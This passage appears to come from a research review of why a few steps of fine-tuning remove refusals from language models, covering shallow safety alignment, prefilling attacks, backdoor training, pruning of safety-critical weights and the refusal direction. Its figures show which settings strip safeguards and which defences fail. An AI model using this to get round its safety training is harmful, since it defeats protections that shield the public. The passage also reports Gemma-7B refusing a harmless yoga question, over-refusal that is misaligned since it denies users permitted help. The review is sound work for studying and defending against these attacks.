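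| Batch size | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

With 330 test requests, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, but the effect of the learning rate is far larger.

If every step is small enough, the result of gradient descent depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Starting from a batch size of 128 and the lower learning rate, cutting the batch size to 16 gave eight times as many steps and raised the harmfulness rate from 16.1% to 23.6%. Multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 instead raised it to 34.2%, even though this increased the product less. So the size of the individual steps seems to have mattered, as well as their total. The small-step approximation may start to fail here. Malladi and colleagues suspected the same cause when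 fine-tuning with Adam did not behave like a kernel method on news topics.

Gradient noise is another possible explanation, because small batches give noisier gradients and noisy steps partly cancel. A common rule of thumb for Adam is that cutting the batch size by a factor of eight has about the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. By that rule the two changes should have done similar damage, and they did not. But the rule is only approximate, and Qi and colleagues say only that larger and less stable updates may be responsible. The table makes strict laziness less likely for the more aggressive runs but provides little evidence about the gentler ones.

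### Adding refusals to the mix

The third prediction was that opposite examples cancel each other out. Qi and colleagues tested something close to this by adding refusals of harmful requests to the 100 harmful examples and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture.

The simplest version of the linearised model assumes that all the examples overlap equally. The updates from harmful examples and refusals then cancel out when the fine-tuned model's chance of complying equals the share of harmful examples in the mixture. With 100 harmful examples and 50 refusals, for instance, the predicted chance is 100/150, or 67%.

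| Refusals added to 100 harmful examples | Compliance at which the pushes balance | Measured harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 72.1% |
| 50 | 67% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 50% | 23.0% |

The simple model gets the direction right, but the refusals had a much stronger effect than it predicts. There are several possible reasons. Refusals resemble one another more than harmful answers do, so they may overlap more and reinforce each other. The model also starts out refusing, and five passes may not be enough to reach the balance point. Since the test takes only the most probable token, a model that is slightly more likely to refuse every request would score 0%, not just under 50%. These explanations are all compatible with lazy training, so the mismatch is evidence against equal overlap, not against linearity.

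It is harder to explain why the benefit levelled off. The second 50 refusals lowered the rate by only 3.4 points, and even 100 did not bring it back to the original 1.8%. Similarly, mixing 250 refusals into Alpaca cut the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but mixing in 1,000 left it at 22.1%. Perhaps the added refusals had little overlap with some of the test requests, so adding more would not help with those. Qi and colleagues note that the original model learned to refuse through RLHF, and that supervised training on refusals may not restore the same level of safety.

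The order of training examples seems to matter a great deal. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models until they complied with harmful requests, then trained them on a single safety example. A few passes over that example fully restored the models' refusals, regardless of model size or the number of harmful examples used.

The linearised model can account for both this result and the 100 refusals that left GPT-3.5 Turbo at 23.0%, although the contrast looks surprising. After harmful fine-tuning, refusal is the improbable target, so one example of it has a large effect, and no harmful examples remain to push the other way. The number of earlier harmful examples should matter little because each further one has less effect once the model complies reliably, so the margin after 1,000 examples may not be far below the margin after 100. A nonlinear network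 could also behave this way, but the result does suggest that harmful fine-tuning leaves most of the mechanism for refusing in place.

### The number of examples and the distance moved

The number of fine-tuning examples is a poor guide to how far the weights moved. A developer can train on one example for a thousand steps, and can choose a high learning rate. Adam makes the number even less informative, because its steps can stay sizeable when the gradients are small. So if ten examples remove refusals, the change in the weights isn't necessarily small.

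The number of steps and the learning rate give a rough upper limit on how far each weight can move, since Adam changes each weight by at most about the learning rate in one step. For the Llama-2 runs of Qi and colleagues, the limits are as follows, with the ten-example run set to 1.

| Training data | Steps | Ceiling on each weight's movement | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 5 | 1 | 50.0% |
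| 50 harmful examples | 25 | 5 | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 50 | 10 | 80.0% |
| Dolly | about 114 | 9 | 12.1% |
| Alpaca | about 390 | 31 | 16.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | about 625 | 50 | 18.8% |

The run on 100 harmful examples and the run on Dolly have almost the same ceiling on distance moved, but the first ended at 80% and the second at 12%. The actual distances may differ more than the ceilings, because steps on varied data partly cancel. Still, the direction of movement clearly matters much more than the maximum distance, as we would expect if damage depends on overlapping gradients.

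*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) also argues against treating fine-tuning as movement in a random direction. Random updates should reduce safety smoothly, but other researchers have seen models stay safe for several steps and then fail quickly. This is good evidence against random drift, but it isn't evidence against lazy training, which can also produce a sudden collapse, as the previous section showed.

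The weight changes in the ten-example run were probably small in the everyday sense. If a typical weight in Llama-2 is about 0.02, a reasonable guess for a model of this kind, the ceiling on these changes is about 1% of that size. That is near the bottom of the range Wang measured for entire post-training runs.

But as Yang and colleagues pointed out, a small change per weight can still be large in its strongest direction. In Llama-2-7b, which is 4,096 units wide, a 1% change whose entries reinforced one another perfectly could be of the same order in that direction as a random matrix with entries as large as the original weights. Real updates will be less extreme. A better test of laziness would be to apply half of the weight change and check whether each request's margin falls half as far, which can't be determined from harmfulness rates.

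Some later studies have measured changes in the network's activations (the signals passing between layers), not in its weights. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tracked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it trained on ten harmful examples. They found a small set of directions in the activations that are associated with refusing. During training, harmful requests activated these directions less and less. When Asif and Amiri looked for the refusal directions again in the partly trained model, the directions had rotated. The rotation fits poorly with a model in which features stay strictly fixed. But lazy training allows hidden activations to change a little, and the rotation doesn't show whether the output was still close to linear in the weights.

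*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) measured how activations shifted after fine-tuning on reasoning data. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the activations for harmful prompts moved away from the safety direction in all the layers of interest, by 7.08 on average. In a model with 3 billion parameters, they moved away from it in some layers and toward it in others. Safety also fell more on prompts whose activations shifted more. The 7.08 average is hard to interpret without knowing how large the activations normally are.

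### Later and larger models

Newer models are not clearly harder to break. After training on Asif and Amiri's ten examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fulfilled 69% to 75% of harmful requests, depending on the test set, and Google's Gemma-2-9B fulfilled 68% to 74%. These rates are higher than the 50% for Llama-2, but the tests and judges were different.

Larger models are vulnerable too. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on 51 harmful examples. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons, but after fine-tuning, compliance reached as much as 95%. The models' knowledge of the subject hardly changed, but their scores on harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in the larger models. Because fine-tuning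 did more than remove refusals in these runs, "small perturbation" describes the change less well than it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *TamperBench*, testing nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each model and attack, they searched for the most damaging settings, but rejected any that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by more than 10%. They graded answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

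In a smaller follow-up with 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, against 0.81 for its 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, against 0.83. A more capable model writes more specific and convincing answers once it complies, which raises its score, so these results don't necessarily mean that large models lose their refusals more easily.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can also lose their refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss for worst-case risks. Further reinforcement learning brought refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% while keeping the model's capabilities. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data lowered the safety score of gpt-oss-20b, from the same family,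 from 99.6 to 66.9 on one set of harmful requests and from 85.5 to 22.1 on another. The size of the drop evidently depends a lot on the test, which is one more reason not to rank models across studies.

Microsoft (2026) used only one prompt, a fairly mild request about fake news. Training gpt-oss-20b on it made the model more permissive in every category of a broad safety test. According to TechInformed, the study covered fifteen models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, including reasoning models. The spread from one subject to all the others suggests that the gradients of very different harmful requests overlap a lot. It doesn't show how far the weights moved, though. The method is a form of reinforcement learning that can generate many answers to the same prompt, so training on one prompt may involve many steps.

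There is less evidence about closed models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the benign experiments on GPT-4o-mini as well as on open models. GPT-4o-mini still refused more often than the open models, but fine-tuning could make the answers it gave more toxic. The researchers also fine-tuned five copies of each model in nearly the same way on Alpaca and found that their harmfulness varied, so the single runs that much of this literature relies on are somewhat noisy. None of these studies covers the leading closed models of late 2026.

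Defences can help when the developer controls the fine-tuning. Asif and Amiri penalised changes along the refusal directions while training on the same ten harmful examples, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then complied with at most 2% of harmful requests. Someone who has the weights can leave out the penalty. For that case, Hossain and colleagues tested seven methods that try to build resistance into the model before its release, and none withstood the full set of attacks without a large loss of ability. Some did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. One defence, Booster, with tuned settings, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under that attack. Against the full-strength version, every Booster setting they tested still gave a score of 0.82 or higher. Such defences seem to increase the training needed to remove refusals, without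 making the refusals permanent.

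## Why do the first few output tokens matter so much?

A few examples may be enough to remove refusals because a chat model usually declines a harmful request in its first few words, and the rest of the answer follows from them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of these first tokens, which they called shallow safety alignment. If safety training changes little else, fine-tuning only has to reverse those changes. This makes a small perturbation more plausible, but it doesn't show how far the weights have to move.

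### What a refusal opening does

Llama-2-7B-Chat begins with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments. To see how much those words matter, Qi and colleagues tested base models, which have been pretrained but not safety-trained. They wrote the first words of the answer and let the base model continue, which is called prefilling. The table gives the harmfulness rates.

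| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Compliance rarely follows an opening apology and refusal, and models evidently learn this in pretraining. Safety training therefore only has to make that opening likely, because the base model can already write the rest of the refusal.

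Prefilling can also make harmful answers more likely. The team collected a harmful answer to each request from a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. Without prefilling, Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered these requests harmfully. When the team supplied the first five tokens of the harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

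The team also used these harmful answers to compare each chat model with its base model. At each position, they gave both models the request and the harmful answer up to that point, then measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) reports a similar decline in Llama-3.1-8B, from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 further on. KL divergence measures only how much the predictions differ, and the difference could be a matter of style. But together with the prefilling results, the decline suggests that safety training had little effect on the models' predictions later in a harmful answer.

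The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a compliant opening multiplied by the probability of continuing harmfully after it. Suppose a chat model opens compliantly 1.5% of the time and continues harmfully in 90% of those cases, so it gives a harmful answer about 1.4% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a compliant opening to 90% and doesn't change the probability of continuing harmfully, the model gives a harmful answer 81% of the time.

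### Six steps of harmful fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 experiments and tracked each token position separately. At the start, the loss and gradients were much larger on the first few tokens of the compliant answers than on later ones. After a few steps, the model's predictions had also changed most for those first tokens. We would expect this from the tangent kernel's update formula, in which the push is larger when the target token is less probable.

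The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. As an earlier section showed, a constant kernel can produce a collapse this sudden, and it can also come close to the measured rates.

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Qi and colleagues. If the attack success rate is the probability that the model starts to comply, the refusal margin begins at ln(0.985/0.015), or 4.18. In this example, each training step lowers the margin by 1.7 times the current probability of refusing. The factor 1.7 is the learning rate multiplied by the kernel overlap, and it stays constant because the kernel does.

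| Steps | Refusal margin | Calculated compliance | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.18 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2.51 | 8% | |
| 2 | 0.94 | 28% | 22.4% |
| 3 | −0.28 | 57% | |
| 4 | −1.01 | 73% | 76.4% |
| 5 | −1.47 | 81% | |
| 6 | −1.79 | 86% | 87.9% |

The margin falls most in the first step, but the softmax makes compliance rise most in the third.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a more general version of this for whole answers, assuming that the kernel stays relatively stable. Let p be the probability that an answer will be safe, given what the model has written so far. A small change in the logits then changes p in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is about 0.015 when p is 98.5% and 0.25 when p is 50%, so the same change in the logits has about 17 times as much effect when p is 50%.

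The factor p(1 − p) explains the importance of early tokens better than the other weight in the formula, which is the probability of each possible beginning of an answer. Once an answer has clearly become a refusal or a compliant answer, p is close to 1 or 0, and changing the later logits makes little difference to safety. Huang and colleagues connect the probability weight to shallow safety alignment, since any particular beginning becomes less probable as it gets longer. But there are also more possible beginnings at longer lengths, and the probabilities at each length still add up to one, so this weight does not by itself favour early positions.

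The fit in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because it has one adjustable constant and only three points to match. A different rule, in which the margin falls by 1.35 at every step regardless of the probability of refusing, gives 18%, 77% and 98%. Qi and colleagues trained with AdamW, which may behave more like the second rule early in training. The measured rate is about midway between the two rules' predictions after two steps, and slightly closer to the second rule's after four. Only the last point clearly favours the first rule, and the measured rate there may have a ceiling, since the judge counted only the most harmful answers.

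Treating a rate over 330 requests as one probability is also a simplification. Some requests presumably started with much smaller margins than others, so the measured curve partly reflects how many requests had flipped by each step. The sampling method makes this problem worse, because at each position the team sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 60% of the probability. If a model had a 70% chance of opening with "Sorry" and a 30% chance of "Sure", this method would always choose "Sorry". A 1.5% success rate therefore does not mean a 1.5% chance of complying with each request, and the typical starting margin could have been well above 4.18.

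So the fit doesn't show that the kernel stayed constant. A proper test would measure the margin for every request after every step and compare it with the value predicted from the initial gradients.

Huang and colleagues' experiments on newer models have a similar limitation. The team taught the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to follow instructions, trained them to give safe answers and then trained them on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to about where it had started, however long the safety training had lasted. A linear model could explain this, because extra safety training adds little to the margin once the model is already almost certain to refuse. Models that had learned refusals from a fixed template lost them faster than models that had learned varied ones, even when both started equally safe. The team presents these results as consistent with its theory. It did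 not measure the kernel, which is impractical at this scale, and it limits the theory to supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

Ordinary data can also produce large gradients on the first tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat often opens harmless answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in many datasets have no such opening. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model to write database queries, attack success reached 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% after more than 600. On a dataset of dialogue summaries, it reached 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% by the end. Qi and colleagues suspect that the large early updates to how the model opens harmless answers also disturb how it opens refusals.

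### Why safety training stays shallow

The training data may be enough to explain why the first few tokens matter so much. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning have no reason to write an answer that begins to help with a crime and then refuses. In RLHF, the model learns from scores on its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training on what to do after one. Qi and colleagues give both explanations. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a different team (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), adds that in preference data, the differences that mark the preferred answer are often concentrated in the early tokens.

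Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that training would concentrate on the opening even if every example were a complete refusal. Once a base model has read the start of a refusal, it can predict the rest. Suppose it gives the correct next token a probability of more than 1 − ε, where ε is small. Let A be the softmax Jacobian, a table of how much each token's probability changes with each logit. The sum of the squared entries of A satisfies

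‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σpᵢ² ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

where the pᵢ are the probabilities of all the possible next tokens. If the next token is 99% certain, for example, the sum is less than 0.02, and small changes in the logits hardly affect the probabilities. If the logit gradients are no larger than some constant C, the chain rule limits the gradient of the probabilities with respect to the weights to C√(2ε). Lyu and colleagues use this to show that the later tokens contribute little to the gradient in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They then extend the argument to many steps of gradient descent.

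Lyu and colleagues' measurements support only a weaker version of their assumption. They took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured how probable each next token was under the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The average probability rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to about 0.5. They call this a "soft" version of the assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where a writer can express the same idea in many ways.

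The bound, however, depends on the exact token, not its meaning. With ε at 0.5, it gives ‖A‖² < 1, which is always true because ‖A‖² cannot exceed 0.25 for any set of probabilities. The bound is informative only when the next token has a probability above about 87%. Since 0.5 is an average, some later tokens probably reach this level, but many others must fall well short of it.

The prediction error is a more realistic measure. For a token with a probability of 0.5, it is 0.5, about half of the 0.985 for an opening that the model almost never uses. Each later token therefore contributes less to the gradient, but there are many more of them. Qi and colleagues quote one Llama-2 refusal that has 325 tokens. Unless their contributions cancel out, the later tokens could add more to the total gradient than the opening does. Extending the analysis to many steps also requires a learning rate low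 enough to limit how far the weights can move in total. This partly assumes the small perturbation that a theory of lazy fine-tuning would need to establish.

In a related explanation, Bach and colleagues argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they depend on shorter chains of earlier text and influence everything that comes after, while the signal for later tokens decays. This would be more convincing for older recurrent networks, which pass information along one token at a time. Nearly all language models are now transformers, in which every token goes through the same number of layers and the same weights serve every position. The decline in KL divergence fits this explanation and the others equally well.

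Bach and colleagues also counted "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. In harmful contexts there were about 45 at early positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 in ordinary contexts. They interpret these tokens as signs of incomplete safety training, but any two models that differ will produce some, because each model's probabilities add up to one. Most of the tokens were punctuation and other formatting. The comparison also paired the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with the instruction-following version of Llama-3-8B, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with safety training.

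Making these tokens less likely while the model generated its answer cut the success rate of prefilled harmful openings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little effect on most tests of ability. This is good evidence that changing the later predictions can make a model safer, but it doesn't explain why the original training didn't change them.

In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) studies training that lowers the expected harm of a model's answers while keeping the model close to the base model, without assuming that later tokens are predictable. Each position's contribution to the harm gradient is the covariance between the expected harm of the finished answer, once the model has chosen the token at that position, and the gradient of that token's log-probability. If every possible token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. For example, the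 next word after "I apologize, but I cannot" may be hard to predict, but if the answer will be harmless whichever word the model picks, that position contributes nothing to the harm gradient.

The gradient is exactly zero only if the opening completely settles whether the answer will be harmful. In practice it doesn't, since the Llama-2 base model still gave harmful answers 16.4% of the time after "I cannot". For such cases, Young proves that the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of how much that position still affects harm. So the effect of safety training should fade over the first several tokens instead of stopping at a particular one.

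Because all positions share the same weights, training on the opening also changes later predictions. Young shows that if the opening has already determined whether the response is harmful, these later changes are unrelated to harmfulness. The KL divergence at late positions can then be above zero even though the model has become no better at recovering from a harmful start. Bach and colleagues' measurements on Llama-3.1-8B somewhat fit this pattern, with a KL divergence of about 0.5 at late positions and harmful continuations after 47.5% of prefilled openings. Confirming it would require checking whether the base model recovers equally badly.

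If Young is right, the changes should occur wherever the model decides whether to answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It describes a model trained to write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer. The KL divergence between the models with and without this training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then gradually vanishes. The first tokens probably matter in ordinary chat models because that is where the model decides whether to answer, not because they come first.

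None of these explanations settles whether fine-tuning is lazy. Young's gradient formula is exact for any weights, so it holds whether or not the kernel changes during training.

### Protecting the opening

If fine-tuning removes refusals mainly by changing the opening, holding the opening in place should preserve them. Qi and colleagues tested this with a modified loss that multiplies the gradient for each target token by

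2/(1 + r^β)

where r is how many times more probable the token has become than it was in the original model, and β sets the strength of the constraint. At the start of training r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and training proceeds normally. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all the others. By the time a target token has become ten times as probable, its gradient has shrunk to 48% of its normal size if it is the first token, 2% if it is one of the next four and 89% if it comes later.

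The table shows attack success rates after ordinary and constrained fine-tuning. In the second row, the training data teach the model to see itself as completely obedient. In the third, they teach it to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger and refuse the rest. That row's rates are for requests with the trigger.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary | Llama-2-7B-Chat, constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, ordinary | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, constrained |
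|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

The constraint didn't prevent useful learning. Before training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2 answered 25.5% correctly. After training, it answered 37.4% correctly with the constraint and 41.7% without it.

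Constraining the opening tokens more than the rest was important. With β at 0.1 for every token, 100 harmful examples still raised attack success to 86.2%. With β at 2 for every token, attack success was only 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell to 2.1%.

The constraint also needed a warm-up, in which the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps. Without the warm-up, attack success reached 29.1% instead of 4.6%. The multiplier begins at 1, so the first steps are as damaging as in ordinary fine-tuning, which raised attack success to 22.4% in two steps.

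These results are also evidence about the kernel. The multiplier can weaken the push toward compliance but never reverse it, and training on the later tokens of the harmful answers continued at almost full strength. If that training had strongly affected the opening, refusals would have disappeared despite the constraint. Refusals mostly survived, so either the gradients for the later tokens overlap little with those for the opening, or the later tokens were already probable enough that training on them had little effect. Both are compatible with a linear model.

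Developers need to protect more than the first few output tokens. *No, of Course I Can!* shows that fine-tuning can also remove refusals without relying on those tokens.

### Making refusals deeper

Qi and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, training Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after it had begun to comply. They trained it to refuse 256 harmful requests, and in half of the cases the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's original answers to preserve its other behaviour.

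This cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 42.1% to 2.8% with five harmful tokens supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40, while hardly changing the model's abilities.

However, the protection didn't extend far beyond the depth of the training examples. When the harmful part of those examples was at most five tokens long, attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time with five prefilled tokens but 41.8% of the time with 40. Learning to recover at one position evidently transfers much better to nearby positions than to distant ones. A linear model could explain this if gradients overlap less between distant positions than between nearby ones.

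Lyu and colleagues found that a model with deepened refusals can also abandon a refusal after starting it, so deepening refusals is not enough on its own. They cut off a refusal at a random point and added the beginning of a harmful answer. When the added text was 50 tokens long, a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with deepened refusals continued harmfully in 22.3% of cases, compared with 9.0% when the same amount of harmful text came at the very start of the answer. Training on examples with harmful text in the middle lowered the rate to 3.4% for attacks that add harmful text after a partial refusal.

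Deeper refusals were much less useful against harmful fine-tuning. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the model with deeper refusals had an attack success rate of 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary chat model. Deeper refusals helped more when the fine-tuning data was ordinary. After training on the dialogue summaries, the model with deeper refusals had an attack success rate of 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the model without them.

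The update formula suggests why training a model to refuse at later tokens protects it less against harmful fine-tuning than against fine-tuning on dialogue summaries. A harmful training example contains a compliant target at every position. If the model has learned to refuse at the fortieth token, the compliant fortieth token has become improbable, so it produces a large gradient. There are more refusals to remove, but harmful fine-tuning trains against all of them at once. Dialogue summaries contain no such targets.

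### The first token in reasoning models

The opening is less informative about whether a model will refuse if the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Most of the models' responses to harmful requests began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. The refusal margin, which compares "Sorry" with "Sure", would not show whether such a model will refuse.

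The first token still had a large effect on safety. Yang and colleagues measured activity along internal directions associated with refusing, and compared each reasoning model with an ordinary chat model from the same family. This activity was fairly similar in the two models while they processed a harmful request, but at the first generated token it dropped sharply in the reasoning model and stayed strong in the chat model. Forcing the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", cut the attack success rate from 49.2% to 20.1% in a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen, and from 37.4% to 4.5% in an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama. Longer safety phrases brought little or no further benefit.

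It is less clear that the drop in refusal activity causes the unsafe answers. On the team's normalised scale, the gap between the reasoning model and the chat model widened at the first token by only 20% in the Qwen pair but by 189% in the Llama pair. Yet the Qwen-based reasoning model was less safe than the Llama-based one. The Qwen comparison is also imperfect because the reasoning model came from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, not from the chat model used for comparison.

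## Does refusal sit in a low-rank part of the network?

Safety training may be shallow inside the network as well as in the first few tokens, which Qi and colleagues studied. Other researchers have found that refusal depends heavily on a small share of the weights, or on one direction in the activations. If refusal depends on so little of the network, a small update could remove it, and training on one harmful request could easily make the model less likely to refuse others.

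Findings about a network's activations don't necessarily hold for its weights. The weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, whereas the network computes new activations for every token. In Llama-2-7B, the main activation at each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a direction is a particular pattern across that list. A single direction can control refusal even if weights in every layer help produce that direction.

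### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for safety-critical weights in two Llama-2 chat models. They scored each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss, which gives a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero. They calculated one set of scores on refusals of harmful requests and another on answers to ordinary instructions.

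Removing the weights with the highest safety scores from the 7-billion-parameter model eliminated refusals, but it also cut average accuracy on six language tests from 58% to about 35%. Random guessing would score about 37%, so the model had lost nearly all its ability on these tests. The team then removed only weights that mattered for refusals and not for ordinary instructions. This raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% after removing less than 3% of the weights, and accuracy stayed above 50%. When they analysed ranks instead of individual weights, removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in a matrix, or about 2.5%, was enough to seriously weaken the model's safety training. One such edit raised attack success to 71% under normal use and left accuracy at 58%.

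Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, did a similar experiment with whole neurons and channels. They classed only 1.3% of these units in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 1.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as serving safety alone. Without a system prompt, removing these units raised attack success from 18% to 84% in the Llama-2 model and from 29% to 93% in the Llama-3 model. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points in the Llama-2 model and 3.6 in the Llama-3 model.

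These percentages cover only the part of the network that refusal does not share with other abilities. In Llama-2, Li and Kim found that about 71% of the units contributed to both safety and ordinary ability. This much sharing is unsurprising, because a model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful.

### Freezing the critical parts

If fine-tuning removed refusals by changing only the safety-critical weights, freezing those weights should preserve refusals. Wei and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured the following attack success rates:

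| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped with ten examples but made almost no difference with 100. Wei and colleagues say the examples came from Alpaca, yet ten of them did more damage than the whole dataset did in the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues. Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, which may explain some of the gap.

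Li and Kim were more optimistic. They fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly while freezing the safety-only units and the most important of the shared ones, 7.5% of the units in all. In Llama-2, freezing these units reduced the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 16.1% to 7.2% on Alpaca and from 18.8% to 10.6% on Dolly. It helped less in Llama-3, where the rate fell from 23.0% to 19.4% on Alpaca and from 37.2% to 28.2% on Dolly. Even when they froze all the shared units too, leaving about 28% of Llama-2's units free to change, the rate rose from 0.3% to 4.5% on Alpaca and 9.0% on Dolly. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* states that freezing lets a model "retain its safety attributes", a stronger claim than these results support.

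Both experiments fit the idea that freezing slows the loss of refusals without preventing it. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. The linearised model offers a simpler explanation. The kernel overlap between two prompts is a sum over all the weights:

k(x, x′) = Σ gᵢ(x) gᵢ(x′)

Here gᵢ is the rate at which the refusal margin changes with weight i. Freezing a weight removes its term from the sum. If the frozen weights account for 60% of the overlap, each training step has 40% of its former effect, and the same damage takes about two and a half times as many steps. Ten examples might then be too few to remove refusals, while 100 would still be enough. Neither team measured how much of the overlap the frozen weights accounted for, so both explanations remain possible.

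### One direction in the activations

Evidence that refusal is concentrated comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and found in each one a single direction in the activations that controls refusal. Erasing that direction made the models answer many harmful requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

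Arditi and colleagues also showed that a rank-one change to the weight matrices can have the same effect as erasing the direction, so a low-rank update is enough to remove refusals. Results with LoRA, which makes low-rank updates, are consistent with this. Li and Kim found that Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmfulness rate of 25.2% after LoRA training on Alpaca, compared with 16.1% after full fine-tuning.

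The direction does not always account for all of a model's refusal behavior. After the rank-one change, Llama-2-7B fulfilled 79.9% of harmful test requests without its default system prompt, but only 22.6% with it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen-7B showed no such difference. Llama-2 can evidently still refuse without the direction if something in the prompt encourages it to.

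Erasing a single direction can switch refusal off, but that direction can also carry information the model uses for other things. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) report that erasing the refusal direction from Gemma-2-2B lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8. They also searched for a direction with fewer side effects and found one that controlled refusal about as well and left the score at 51.4.

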